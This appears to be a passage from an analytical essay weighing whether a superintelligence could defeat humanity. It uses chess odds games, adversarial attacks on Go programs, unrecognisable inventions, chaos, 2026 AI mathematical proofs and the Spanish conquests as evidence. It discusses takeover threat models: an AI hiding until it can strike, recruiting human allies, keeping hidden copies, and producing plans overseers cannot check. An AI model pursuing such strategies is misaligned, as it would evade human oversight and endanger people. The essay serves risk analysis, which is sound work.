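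The time limit probably matters most. At rook odds, Leela performed at 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters and at 2321 in the classical games in Jerusalem, a drop of about 600 points. If queen odds followed the same pattern, the break-even rating in classical chess would be around 1750. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Kaufman's estimate was for 5+3, which already gives the human more time than 3+2. A new queen-odds network has also since gained about 50 points in tests against other programs, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. So the old estimate was probably wrong by a few hundred points for slow chess, and most of the 850 points come from the difference in time limits.

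Slower games favour the human. A player with an extra queen or rook starts with a winning position, so Leela depends on the human making mistakes, and people make fewer when they have more time to think. In the forum discussion *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) objected that blitz results prove little because it is "way too easy to make dumb errors" at that speed. Kaufman replied that strong players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. But he accepted that the bots' ratings would be several hundred points lower at long time limits.

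Whittington's objection is a good one about how well Leela plays chess. It is less reassuring about a conflict with a superintelligence, because people might not get to choose the pace. Chess players take turns, so a machine that thinks ten thousand times faster than its opponent still has to wait for each reply. Outside chess, such a machine could act many times before people understood its first action, at least when it did not have to wait for a factory or a laboratory.

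### Better than expected, but still limited

Informed people underestimated how large a handicap skill could overcome. Kaufman recalls that around 2015 the best engine was roughly even with typical grandmasters in blitz at knight odds, and that anyone who suggested queen odds would have seemed to be joking. For decades, a master with an extra rook in a classical game was an obvious favourite. Engines were already far stronger than any human, and the gain since then came largely from programs that learned to exploit the particular mistakes people make. In blitz, an 1100-rated player would have almost no chance against Leela at queen odds, although titotal beat Stockfish nine times in ten at the same handicap.

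Yet with a large enough handicap, the weaker player still wins. Xiong won his match, a typical international master should come out ahead in blitz with an extra queen, and the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player rated 2400 can score evenly against Leela at rook odds in classical chess. Bigger handicaps would let much weaker players win, and an engine left with only its king could not checkmate anyone.

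These results show that a vastly better player does not win from every starting position. It is also risky to declare a particular advantage safe, because chess experts who did so underestimated the advantage needed, and they had far more evidence than anyone has about a superintelligence. A defender who thinks a certain advantage would be just enough should want a good deal more.

### Blind spots

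So far the humans have needed extra material to win, but superhuman players also have weaknesses that an opponent can sometimes exploit without it. The mildest is that Stockfish rates some drawn positions as winning. In the example from *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, Black can draw by moving the king back and forth, but Stockfish does not detect the draw until its search reaches 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, at which point the rules make the game a draw.

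A reader of the essay explains that this flaw has survived because code that detects such positions has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. Every change to Stockfish has to pass a test in which versions of the program play each other, and these positions rarely come up. To exploit the flaw, an opponent would have to steer the game into one of them, and then would usually only draw.

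Researchers found a weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, that an opponent can exploit to win. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo examined thousands of positions before each move and was playing well above human level. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

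The attacking program loses to amateurs at Go. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often predicts its loss only one move before the capture. Much deeper search made KataGo less vulnerable, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

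A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. The expert was the weaker player, but he could overcome this handicap because KataGo could not detect what he was doing.

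Defences have helped only in part. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three of them:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. The improved program stopped losing to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
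- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the defender trained against it. The last attacker still won 42 per cent of games at the same depth of search. A newly trained one needed less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power to win 81 per cent of games at a shallower depth, though it won only 4 per cent when the defender searched more.
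- They built a new Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. It lost 78 per cent of its games to a retrained attacker.

Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which human players easily learn to handle. Tseng and colleagues did find that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and they suggest that training against a wide enough variety of attacks might eventually close the gap.

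People could not count on finding such a trick against a superintelligence. The researchers could consult a copy of KataGo's network as often as they liked, and they could play it repeatedly because it didn't learn from its losses. In a conflict, defenders would need a comparable copy or many rehearsals, and an opponent able to notice a losing pattern might change its play. The attack also worked against other Go programs, so a weakness found in one system could exist in a rival's, but defenders would have to find it before they needed to use it.

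People have blind spots too. A superintelligence could study a vast record of human behaviour and might find an approach that looks harmless to its victims until it is too late. KataGo's nine extra stones did not protect it from an attack it evaluated wrongly, and human institutions with far greater resources than an AI might be just as exposed. Their best protection would be their variety. Every copy of a KataGo network has the same flaw, but governments, companies and individuals differ, so a plan that fools some of them may alarm others.

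### When players can add pieces

titotal does not claim that the chess results show how large an advantage humanity would need. It would have to be far more than 30 per cent more people, since generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered. Secrecy, betrayal and new technology, none of which exists in chess, would all favour the more intelligent side. But the starting imbalance could also be far greater than a queen. If people caught a rogue AI early, it might depend on them for electricity and computers while the world's armies combined against it, and titotal doubts that it could outthink a missile aimed at its server farm.

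The comparison with odds games has a serious weakness, because in those games both players see the handicap and play begins at once. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a hostile AI to hide until it could strike, and if it did, nobody would catch it early. It would be like a player without a queen who could delay the game and collect pieces first. The handicap would still matter during that delay, because an AI that started with little would have to acquire money, hardware or human helpers without attracting attention, and being discovered then could defeat it.

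Humans would also have more options than a chess player. The blog Windows on Theory stresses that, unlike in chess, people in such a conflict can and will use every tool available, which would include other AI systems. They could also change the rules under which an AI operates, for example by cutting off its network access, whereas a chess player who unplugged Leela would forfeit the game.

The fixed set of pieces is the feature of chess that is hardest to apply outside the game. A knight is worth about 3 pawns because everybody knows how it moves and neither player can improve it. Players can invent only new ways of using the same pieces, so chess offers little evidence about whether a superintelligence's inventions would be recognisable. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts that they would be, citing AlphaZero, which discovered no secret shortcut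 to victory. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and won by doing familiar things better and more consistently.

In a real conflict, unlike in chess, either side might build something that didn't exist when it began. The first atomic bombs gave the United States a power that no count of the world's armies in 1939 would have included, although building them took a huge industrial effort. A superintelligence's initial lack of resources would matter much less than Lee suggests if it could create an equally important advantage with modest means. But his objection would mostly hold if every such advantage required mines, factories and years of tests, because the AI would need the resources it lacked.

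## Inventions that could not be recognised even if shown

Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might have thought of running river water over its walls, and a sensible neighbour could have judged the plan without trying it. An air conditioner would have been much harder to judge. It heats a fluid by compressing it, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then cools the fluid by letting it expand. Nobody in the 11th century knew how pressure affects temperature or that electricity could drive a motor. Even someone who drew an exact blueprint by luck would have had no reason to expect the machine to cool anything.

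Yudkowsky calls an agent *strongly uncontainable* when it knows facts that other people lack and can use them to form strategies those people would not recognise as workable even if shown them in advance. This goes further than Vingean uncertainty. A club player who could not have found Stockfish's move can still see what it does to the board, but the 11th-century neighbour would see only a strange metal box.

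Whether an agent is strongly uncontainable depends on what its observers know, and no agent is strongly uncontainable in a game as simple as noughts and crosses. The neighbour would stop being baffled once somebody switched the machine on, and could probably follow an explanation of how it worked.

### Moves, combinations and unknown regularities

People who talk about unforeseeable technology may have any of three kinds of surprise in mind.

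The mildest case is a surprising move under rules everyone knows. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever play at that stage. The program estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in 10,000. Some commentators took it for a mistake, but they could all see it was legal, and they came to admire how it worked with stones elsewhere on the board. AlphaGo won that game. Two games later Lee found a move the program had rated just as unlikely, and it brought him his only win of the match.

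A new combination of known parts is a bigger surprise, because people have not thought of the whole. In 1783 the Montgolfier brothers flew a cloth and paper balloon filled with hot air from a fire. The Romans had cloth and fire, and had seen smoke rise. A Roman engineer who saw a drawing of the balloon could have grasped the idea and tried it with a small bag. The brothers themselves wrongly thought the balloon flew because burning produced a special light gas.

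An air conditioner depends on a regularity in the world that an 11th-century observer would not know. Gene editing with CRISPR is a more recent example. In 1987 biologists noticed odd repeated sequences in the DNA of a bacterium. Others later found that such repeats belong to a bacterial defence against viruses, and in 2012 researchers showed that they could direct one of its enzymes to cut DNA at a place of their choosing. A biologist who saw the gene for that enzyme in 1980 might have recognised it as a gene, but not as the main part of an editing tool. Developing the tool did not require anyone to discover a new law of physics or chemistry.

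The argument that a superintelligence would win by means nobody can now name does not depend on an unknown regularity. Premise 2 is that undiscovered decisive technologies exist, and a new combination of familiar parts would satisfy it. The direct form of the argument requires even less, since in its chess analogy every win consists of legal moves.

Unknown regularities matter most for premise 4, that defenders could not counter the technology in time. If people could read a rogue AI's designs and its orders to laboratories, they might, with enough time and skill, notice a dangerous combination of known parts. But they might approve a device that used an unknown regularity, because nothing in the design would look dangerous to them. Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible" suggests such a device.

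Showing that unrecognisable inventions are unlikely weakens the most striking version of the argument but leaves much of the rest intact. However, an invention can be unrecognisable without being decisive, as with the air conditioner, which does not give its owner the means to conquer a country.

### Are there useful regularities left to find?

The simplest reason to think that some inventions would be unrecognisable to people today is that this has always been true. People in the 10th century had much the same brains as people in the 20th, but could not have recognised many of the best 20th-century solutions to their problems. Any earlier generation that believed it had found all the useful regularities would have been wrong, and the present one would need a good reason to think it is the exception.

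Our understanding of some subjects is also plainly incomplete. Human psychology is complicated, and the ways people have found to exploit it have often been surprising. Even materials can behave unexpectedly. In 1986 two physicists, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, found a ceramic that carried electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than many of their colleagues had thought possible. By then physicists had known the basic equations governing electrons for about sixty years, yet they still do not agree on why such ceramics behave as they do.

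The strongest reason for doubt is that humans now understand some subjects much better than others. Physicists have tested the laws that govern ordinary matter to very high precision. The physicist Sean Carroll has argued that any undiscovered particle or force must interact too weakly, or vanish too quickly, to affect everyday objects, because experiments would otherwise have revealed it. Scholars in the 11th century had no theory to support such a claim. This knowledge is also why nobody expects even a superintelligence to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals.

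This makes a weapon based on a new force of nature very unlikely. It has much less bearing on cells, materials and minds, whose regularities follow from known laws in ways that nobody has worked out. An air conditioner also relies on how fluids behave rather than on exotic physics.

The Fermi paradox is weaker evidence. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why people see no sign of other civilisations when the galaxy is old enough for some to have spread across it. If faster-than-light travel were possible, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain, so it is some evidence against such travel. But intelligent life may be rare. The reasoning also applies only to inventions whose effects would reach other stars, and a technology could defeat everyone on one planet without being visible from another.

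### Describing an invention before anyone has made it

Sceptics who ask for a description of the unknown technology are asking for a kind of prediction that Karl Popper thought impossible. He argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict future knowledge by scientific methods. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either.

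Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), illustrated the point with a conversation in the Stone Age. One speaker predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within the next ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first speaker answers by describing the rim, the spokes and the axle, and in doing so invents the wheel, so its invention is no longer in the future to be predicted.

If Popper and MacIntyre are right, nobody can fully describe an invention that rests on a radically new idea without already having the idea. Failure to describe one is therefore poor evidence that none exists. But a prediction need not be complete. Long before the first aeroplane, people could say that a flying machine would carry a passenger through the air, though they could not say how. Sceptics can fairly ask what a decisive technology would do, roughly how much energy and material it would take,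 and what would limit it.

Popper's argument is also hard to use in support of certainty that a superintelligence would win. He aimed it at thinkers who claimed to know where history was heading, and if we cannot know what future science will contain, we cannot know that it will include a decisive weapon.

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people could eventually understand any invention. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he describes people as "universal explainers", who, given enough time and memory, can understand anything that any mind can. Computers can supply both. On this view, a superintelligence might think faster than people, but its ideas could not be beyond their understanding in the way that human ideas are beyond that of chimpanzees.

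Chess provides a possible counterexample. Programmers have computed perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, and one of these positions is a forced win that takes 549 moves. Experts can confirm that each move is the best available, but often cannot explain why except by citing the search result. Deutsch could answer that there is no further explanation for anyone, human or not, to understand.

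Even if Deutsch is right, his view would not help defenders much. A superintelligence would have no motive to teach its opponents, and people with a week to respond could not use an ability to understand a weapon after several years of study. Deutsch also holds that people can achieve anything the laws of physics do not forbid, provided they have the right knowledge. If so, it is more likely that undiscovered decisive technologies exist, as premise 2 requires.

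### Chaos

Premise 3 requires that a superintelligence could find and build such a technology in time, but some tasks are beyond any intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives pinball as an example. Nobody can plan a shot that takes more than a few bounces, because a tiny error in the ball's starting position soon leads to a completely different path. A machine could still play pinball better than a person, by reacting faster or keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

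In a chaotic system, errors multiply at a roughly constant rate until they swamp the forecast. If τ is the time in which an error grows about 2.7 times, then:

useful forecast time = τ × ln(tolerable error / initial error)

The length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement adds little. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ln(1000) × τ, or about 6.9τ. AI Impacts puts τ below one second for chaotic activity in networks of neurons, so an exact forecast of that activity would gain less than seven seconds. A superintelligence therefore probably could not manipulate people by simulating their brains exactly and testing sentences on the simulation. It could still manipulate them using general knowledge of how people behave, as con artists do.

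The neuroscientist Erik Hoel draws a stronger conclusion in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He regards humanity as a vast chaotic system and asks how an agent could conquer the world if it cannot predict next week's weather. One of his readers replies that an agent doesn't need a forecast if its plan works in any weather.

Engineers regularly design machines to avoid chaos, for example by running a moving part along a track. People can even influence some chaotic systems they cannot predict by repeatedly correcting course. Chaos makes it very hard to believe in a plan that depends on a long chain of exact human reactions, but it is a much weaker objection to a sturdy device. AI Impacts likewise concludes that the advantage of greater intelligence may be smaller than people expect, though not close to zero.

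### The cost of searching

Hoel also appeals to P ≠ NP, the widely held but unproved belief that some problems have answers that are easy to check but no fast general method for finding them. He infers that many problems have no shortcut for any intelligence to discover.

David Manheim, who writes about risks from AI, has raised a similar doubt about inventions. There are so many possible molecular machines that intelligence might add little if the only way to find the good ones were to try them all. For example, living things build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. Each further amino acid multiplies the number by 20, so a computer a trillion times faster than today's could try every sequence only for chains about nine amino acids longer than today's computers can manage.

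But good solutions often follow patterns that a searcher can learn. AlphaGo chose move 37 without examining every possible game because it had learned in training which positions tend to lead to wins. Delivery companies find efficient routes every day, although finding the best route through many stops is famously hard. For Manheim, the issue is whether invention resembles move 37, where a better intuition finds what people miss, or the chess endgames that only exhaustive search can solve. DeepMind's success with protein folding suggests that at least part of biology has learnable patterns. But predicting the shape of a given protein is easier than designing one that does something new inside a living body.

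In October 2026 AI overturned one widely assumed limit on search. Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The problem known as 3-SAT asks whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. Under the exponential-time hypothesis, every method of solving it needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, with a method whose number of steps grows as:

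2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The O leaves a constant unspecified. If that constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the formula falls permanently below 2^n only when a problem has more than 65,536 variables. At that size, even the smaller number of steps is far more than any computer could perform. So Hoel's confidence that shortcuts do not exist was too general, but this shortcut does not make hard searches fast, and P ≠ NP remains open.

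### Slow experiments

In Understanding AI, Lee objects that some knowledge can't be gained by thinking alone. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design new forms of life. Lee finds this hard to reconcile with the early chapters of their book, where they argue that engineers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, so nobody can reliably control the result. They also say that nobody, however clever, could have predicted that evolution would give peacocks such large tails. Lee replies that living things are grown too, so anyone who wants to change them must run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong. He makes the same point about wars and elections.

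The peacock example doesn't quite prove Lee's point. Predicting what evolution will produce is harder than designing something that works, because a designer can choose parts that behave predictably and reject the rest. His objection applies better to the things a design has to act on, such as human bodies and societies, which a superintelligence could not choose for their simplicity.

Those who expect faster progress reply that a superintelligence could replace many experiments with simulation. Sotala notes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that experts imagining how a situation will develop usually consider about three causes and six steps, whereas computer models can handle thousands of variables. Modest improvements in method may also bring large gains in foresight. In a forecasting project led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best forecasters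 were as accurate 300 days ahead as the other participants were 100 days ahead.

Sotala also expects machines to learn more from data people already have. One program used the pages people had "liked" on Facebook to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories, and Sotala thinks other apparently unpredictable subjects might become more predictable in the same way.

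A designer can also compensate for uncertainty by over-engineering. A builder who does not know how much weight a bridge will carry can make it several times stronger than it should need to be. A superintelligence that was unsure whether a mechanism would work could include several that would fail for different reasons. Over-engineering reduces the number of tests but requires more material, which might attract attention. It also protects only against the kinds of failure that the designer has thought of.

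These replies are persuasive for new combinations of familiar parts, because a simulation can explore the consequences of the rules programmed into it. They are less persuasive for unknown regularities, which nobody can program in. A simulation built from the basic laws of physics might reveal some of them, but the computation needed to simulate a system exactly rises very steeply with its size. Otherwise the superintelligence would have to learn them from experiments, or notice them in existing data where people had missed them. So the inventions people would find hardest to recognise are generally also the hardest to reach by thought alone.

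Sotala's own evidence, from psychologists who study expertise, is that people become skilled only with long practice and quick, clear feedback. Chess players and weather forecasters get such feedback, while intelligence analysts often never learn whether they were right. This suggests a further limit on a superintelligence, which could practise many of the skills used in a conflict but could not practise defeating humanity.

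### AI discoveries of 2026

AI systems made several discoveries in 2026 that surprised experts, and these are examples of the kinds of surprise such systems produce. The sample is biased, because a discovery that nobody could recognise as one would not have made the news.

Two of the surprises concerned basic problems in computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps for n points. Most specialists believed that no method could lower either exponent. Bill Gasarch explained why in notes that he published two years later in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had tried and failed to find a faster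 method, but he did not count that as mathematical evidence, and he could add only his opinion.

An internal Anthropic model refuted both hypotheses. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened its proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Experts had no trouble recognising the idea. Vassilevska Williams had thought of the same approach years before and tried it with a student, Shyan Akmal, but they had not applied it to the right building block from the theory of matrix multiplication. She was angry with herself when she saw the proof, and judged that she and Akmal could have found it with a couple of prompts to a publicly available model.

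The new method for 3SUM combined known parts in a new way, and it also shows that a surprising discovery need not be powerful. For a list of n numbers, it saves a factor of n^0.0008. Ignoring constants, the list would need about 10^376 numbers before the method halved the work, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

Specialists understood the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis almost as quickly. Anthropic's own paper on it, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), was labelled "Human understanding: some parts". But Computational Complexity reported that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's announcement.

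The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been much harder to absorb. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. In early October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require new concepts, but it did not. The number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and he and other experts were able to work through it.

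On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and he published no readable version. Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later admitted this was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. At a hundred pages a day, a mathematician would need 600 days to read it.

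Mathematicians could nevertheless tell almost at once that the proof was correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes checks he completed by the following day. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker also accepted them.

Understanding the proof took longer. Maksym Radziwiłł, whose techniques had contributed to the October proof, said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the new proof "doesn't answer it at all" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). But five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide that still relied on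 thirteen unproved steps. By 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation with one essential estimate left to prove.

Every step in a proof of this kind has to follow from axioms that mathematicians already accept, so the proof cannot depend on an unknown regularity. Mathematics can therefore provide examples of AI finding moves and combinations that people have missed, but not an equivalent of the air conditioner. The Riemann proof shows that people may fail to follow something even when they know all the rules behind it, because it is too long and draws on too many specialities.

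Mathematicians could use Lean to confirm that the proof worked, but defenders who obtained a 60,000-page engineering plan would have no comparable program for checking what the finished machine would do. A plain-language explanation might not help much either, because an overseer could not assume that even a clear account described what the AI would build. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found a similar mismatch in 2026 when they examined a result about fluid flow that OpenAI had announced. The Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof published with it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

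Defenders could use AI to help them read such a plan, if the AI was loyal and capable enough. Alessandro Masullo wrote a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI. Within about eight hours of Ravi Vakil of Stanford posting it, readers had reported problems that AI models helped them find.

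## Guns against the Aztecs and other historical comparisons

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the Aztecs facing guns as a typical case. In words that Quirk quotes, an attack with technology the victims had not thought possible is "what has usually happened when groups with different levels of technological capabilities meet". Historians have gathered a good deal of evidence that bears on this claim.

The comparisons make somewhat different points. The Aztecs had never seen a gun, so their example concerns weapons that the losing side could not have imagined. The cavalry regiment of 1825 is meant to show how hopeless a fight becomes after two centuries of progress. MIRI's 11th-century army predates any knowledge of gunpowder in Europe, so it would not have known that it lacked a whole class of weapon.

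All three treat two properties as one. A weapon is unforeseen if the defenders had no reason to expect it, and superior if it would beat them even after they had learned all about it. The Romans had never fought war elephants before Pyrrhus of Epirus brought some to Italy in 280 BC, and they helped him win. By 202 BC the Romans knew how to counter elephants, which then had little superiority left. At Zama, Scipio left lanes between his units, and many of Hannibal's elephants ran through them without doing much harm.

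The cavalry regiment's colonel, by contrast, could study machine guns and guided missiles for a year beforehand and still lose. He would probably recognise a machine gun at once as a gun that fires very fast.

Victories won with superior weapons support premise 4, that defenders could not counter the technology in time, but not the further claim that nobody could have named the technology in advance. That claim would need historical cases in which the weapons were both superior and unforeseen, and in which the surprise contributed to the victory.

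### The conquest of Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards. Two years later he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of perhaps 250,000 people. Guns contributed rather little to his victory. The historian Matthew Restall explains in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2004) that cannon were few and hard to move without roads, that humid air spoiled the powder, and that a soldier with a handgun was lucky to fire once before using it as a club.

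Restall thinks the most effective weapon was the steel sword, which was longer and less brittle than the obsidian weapons of Mexican warriors. Samuel Edgerton, an art historian, replied in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) that Restall underrated the horse, because the defenders could not effectively counter a mounted lancer. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), Camilla Townsend also rates horses highly, although Cortés took only fifteen of them inland. She considers ships more important than any weapon because they could keep bringing reinforcements.

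Most of this equipment was old. The military historian Bret Devereaux (2021), in *Collections*, argues that a Roman or Han Chinese army from fifteen centuries earlier would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. Nobody in Mexico had foreseen steel or horses, and both were superior to what was available there, so the comparison still holds, though guns are a poor symbol of it.

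The order of events suggests that the superiority of Spanish weapons mattered more than their novelty. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519, and the city's people, the Mexica, drove him out at the end of June 1520. By Townsend's count, they killed four to six hundred Spaniards and at least a thousand of their allies on the narrow causeways across the lake. This was the Spaniards' worst defeat, and it came while their weapons were still fairly new to the Mexica. The Spaniards took the city in August 1521, when every warrior in it knew what horses and crossbows could do.

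The Mexica adapted quickly. They made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not aim, and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. They captured a cannon, saw that they had neither the ammunition nor the skill to use it, and sank it in the lake. When the Spaniards built a catapult that dropped its stone in the wrong place, the Mexica remembered it as almost comic. They had no trouble recognising the weapons, but they had no iron, horses or gunpowder, and they could not get these in two years by watching the Spaniards.

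By early 1521, ten ships had brought Cortés men, horses and supplies. Smallpox had reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520 and killed many of its people, including its new ruler, Cuitláhuac. Restall names disease, native disunity and steel as the main factors in the Spanish victory, and thinks Cortés would probably have failed if any one of them had been missing. Townsend gives disease less weight because it struck Cortés's allies as well.

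Those allies did most of the fighting. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without them, especially the Tlaxcaltecs, old enemies of the Mexica who contributed tens of thousands of warriors. According to Restall, native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played a secondary part.

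Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have lost without allies, but she argues that technology kept the allies loyal. Cortés burned villages until their leaders sued for peace. Many allies left him after a Spanish defeat in 1521 and, by his account, came back once another ship had delivered powder and crossbows. If she is right, much of the weapons' effect came from convincing other peoples that the Spaniards would win.

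The Tlaxcaltecs misjudged Spain's intentions. Mesoamerican empires usually taxed the cities they defeated and otherwise left them alone, and Carballo thinks this is why Spain's allies did not expect the direct rule that followed. A newcomer can evidently win because its partners fail to anticipate its intentions. That is a reason to worry about AI, but it does not involve unforeseen technology.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso as precedents

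Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), who forecasts AI progress, drew a lesson from the conquistadors that is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky and Soares's. He was responding to people who thought an AI would need god-like technology to take over, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined.

Besides Cortés, Kokotajlo chose Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque as examples. Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic, and seized the emperor Atahualpa at a meeting. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal from enemies who sometimes had more cannon. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with somewhat better technology and strategy can occasionally conquer a large region. He adds that an AI might do it with no new physical technology.

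In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. By his figures, Cortés began the final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so the armies were by then of comparable size. In terms of the chess games, Cortés had replaced his missing pieces before the decisive part of the game. An AI that followed his example would win by recruiting people, and sceptics could ask what steps it would take to do that.

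Devereaux's account of the weapons makes Mexico and Peru doubtful precedents for winning with a modest advantage. He thinks the armies of the Americas were thousands of years behind in military technology, and that any one of steel, horses, disease or disciplined formations would probably have given the invaders an overwhelming advantage. Kokotajlo had described a smaller gap in his talk the year before. He said that Spanish armour was similar to the Aztecs' but better, that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth, and that the Spaniards came close to annihilation several times. If Devereaux is right, only Albuquerque won with a small lead, and he took ports rather than empires, with ships that outclassed most of those he met.

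Matthew Barnett and other critics objected that disease explained the American conquests. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that his lesson applied to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. He argued that even an empire that had lost nine-tenths of its people would still have vastly outnumbered the invaders. But an empire's power depends on more than its population. An epidemic can also kill its leaders and set off a struggle to succeed them, as it did in Peru. The timing in Mexico supports Kokotajlo, since Cortés had reached the capital and won over Tlaxcala before smallpox arrived there.

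Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico, so he adds experience as a second cause. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, while the Incas had heard nothing useful about Mexico. A reader of the talk suggested that kidnapping an emperor at a parley was outside the Incas' frame of reference. Another replied that the Incas understood deception well but had never dealt with strangers like the Spaniards. Townsend describes a similar imbalance in Mexico. In 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell, Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec treasures in Brussels, while the Mexica still had no settled name for the Spaniards.

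The conquistadors' experience is the hardest part of the precedent to apply to AI. A superintelligence could read almost everything people have written about themselves, but it would have no earlier conquests of its own to learn from, so Kokotajlo has to assume that intelligence would substitute for experience. Its opponents would also have an advantage that Atahualpa lacked, because they would have read about Pizarro's conquest.

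### Failed conquests and successful defences

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had cherry-picked his examples. He answered that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell, so the conquistadors did not have many failures for every success. When someone at his talk asked about those who failed, he guessed that six to twelve parties had found little and starved. Restall says failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. His examples include early attempts to conquer Yucatán and campaigns in the mountains of Oaxaca, where people fought back.

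A Portuguese force under Albuquerque also failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. In 1521, the year Tenochtitlan fell, a Chinese fleet drove Portuguese ships away from Tunmen, near modern Hong Kong, and the Chinese later copied Portuguese guns. The Mapuche of southern Chile began with much the same disadvantages as the Aztecs, but had no capital for an invader to seize. They learned to fight on horseback and with long pikes, killed the Spanish governor in 1553, and kept most of their territory until the late 19th century.

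Counting failures can also mislead, because an attacker who fails once may be able to try again. Townsend thinks that if Cortés had lost, some later expedition would have won, because Spain could keep sending them and nobody in Mexico could strike back at Spain. A superintelligence might also be able to try again if it had hidden copies of itself, but not if people could find it and shut it down after its first attempt.

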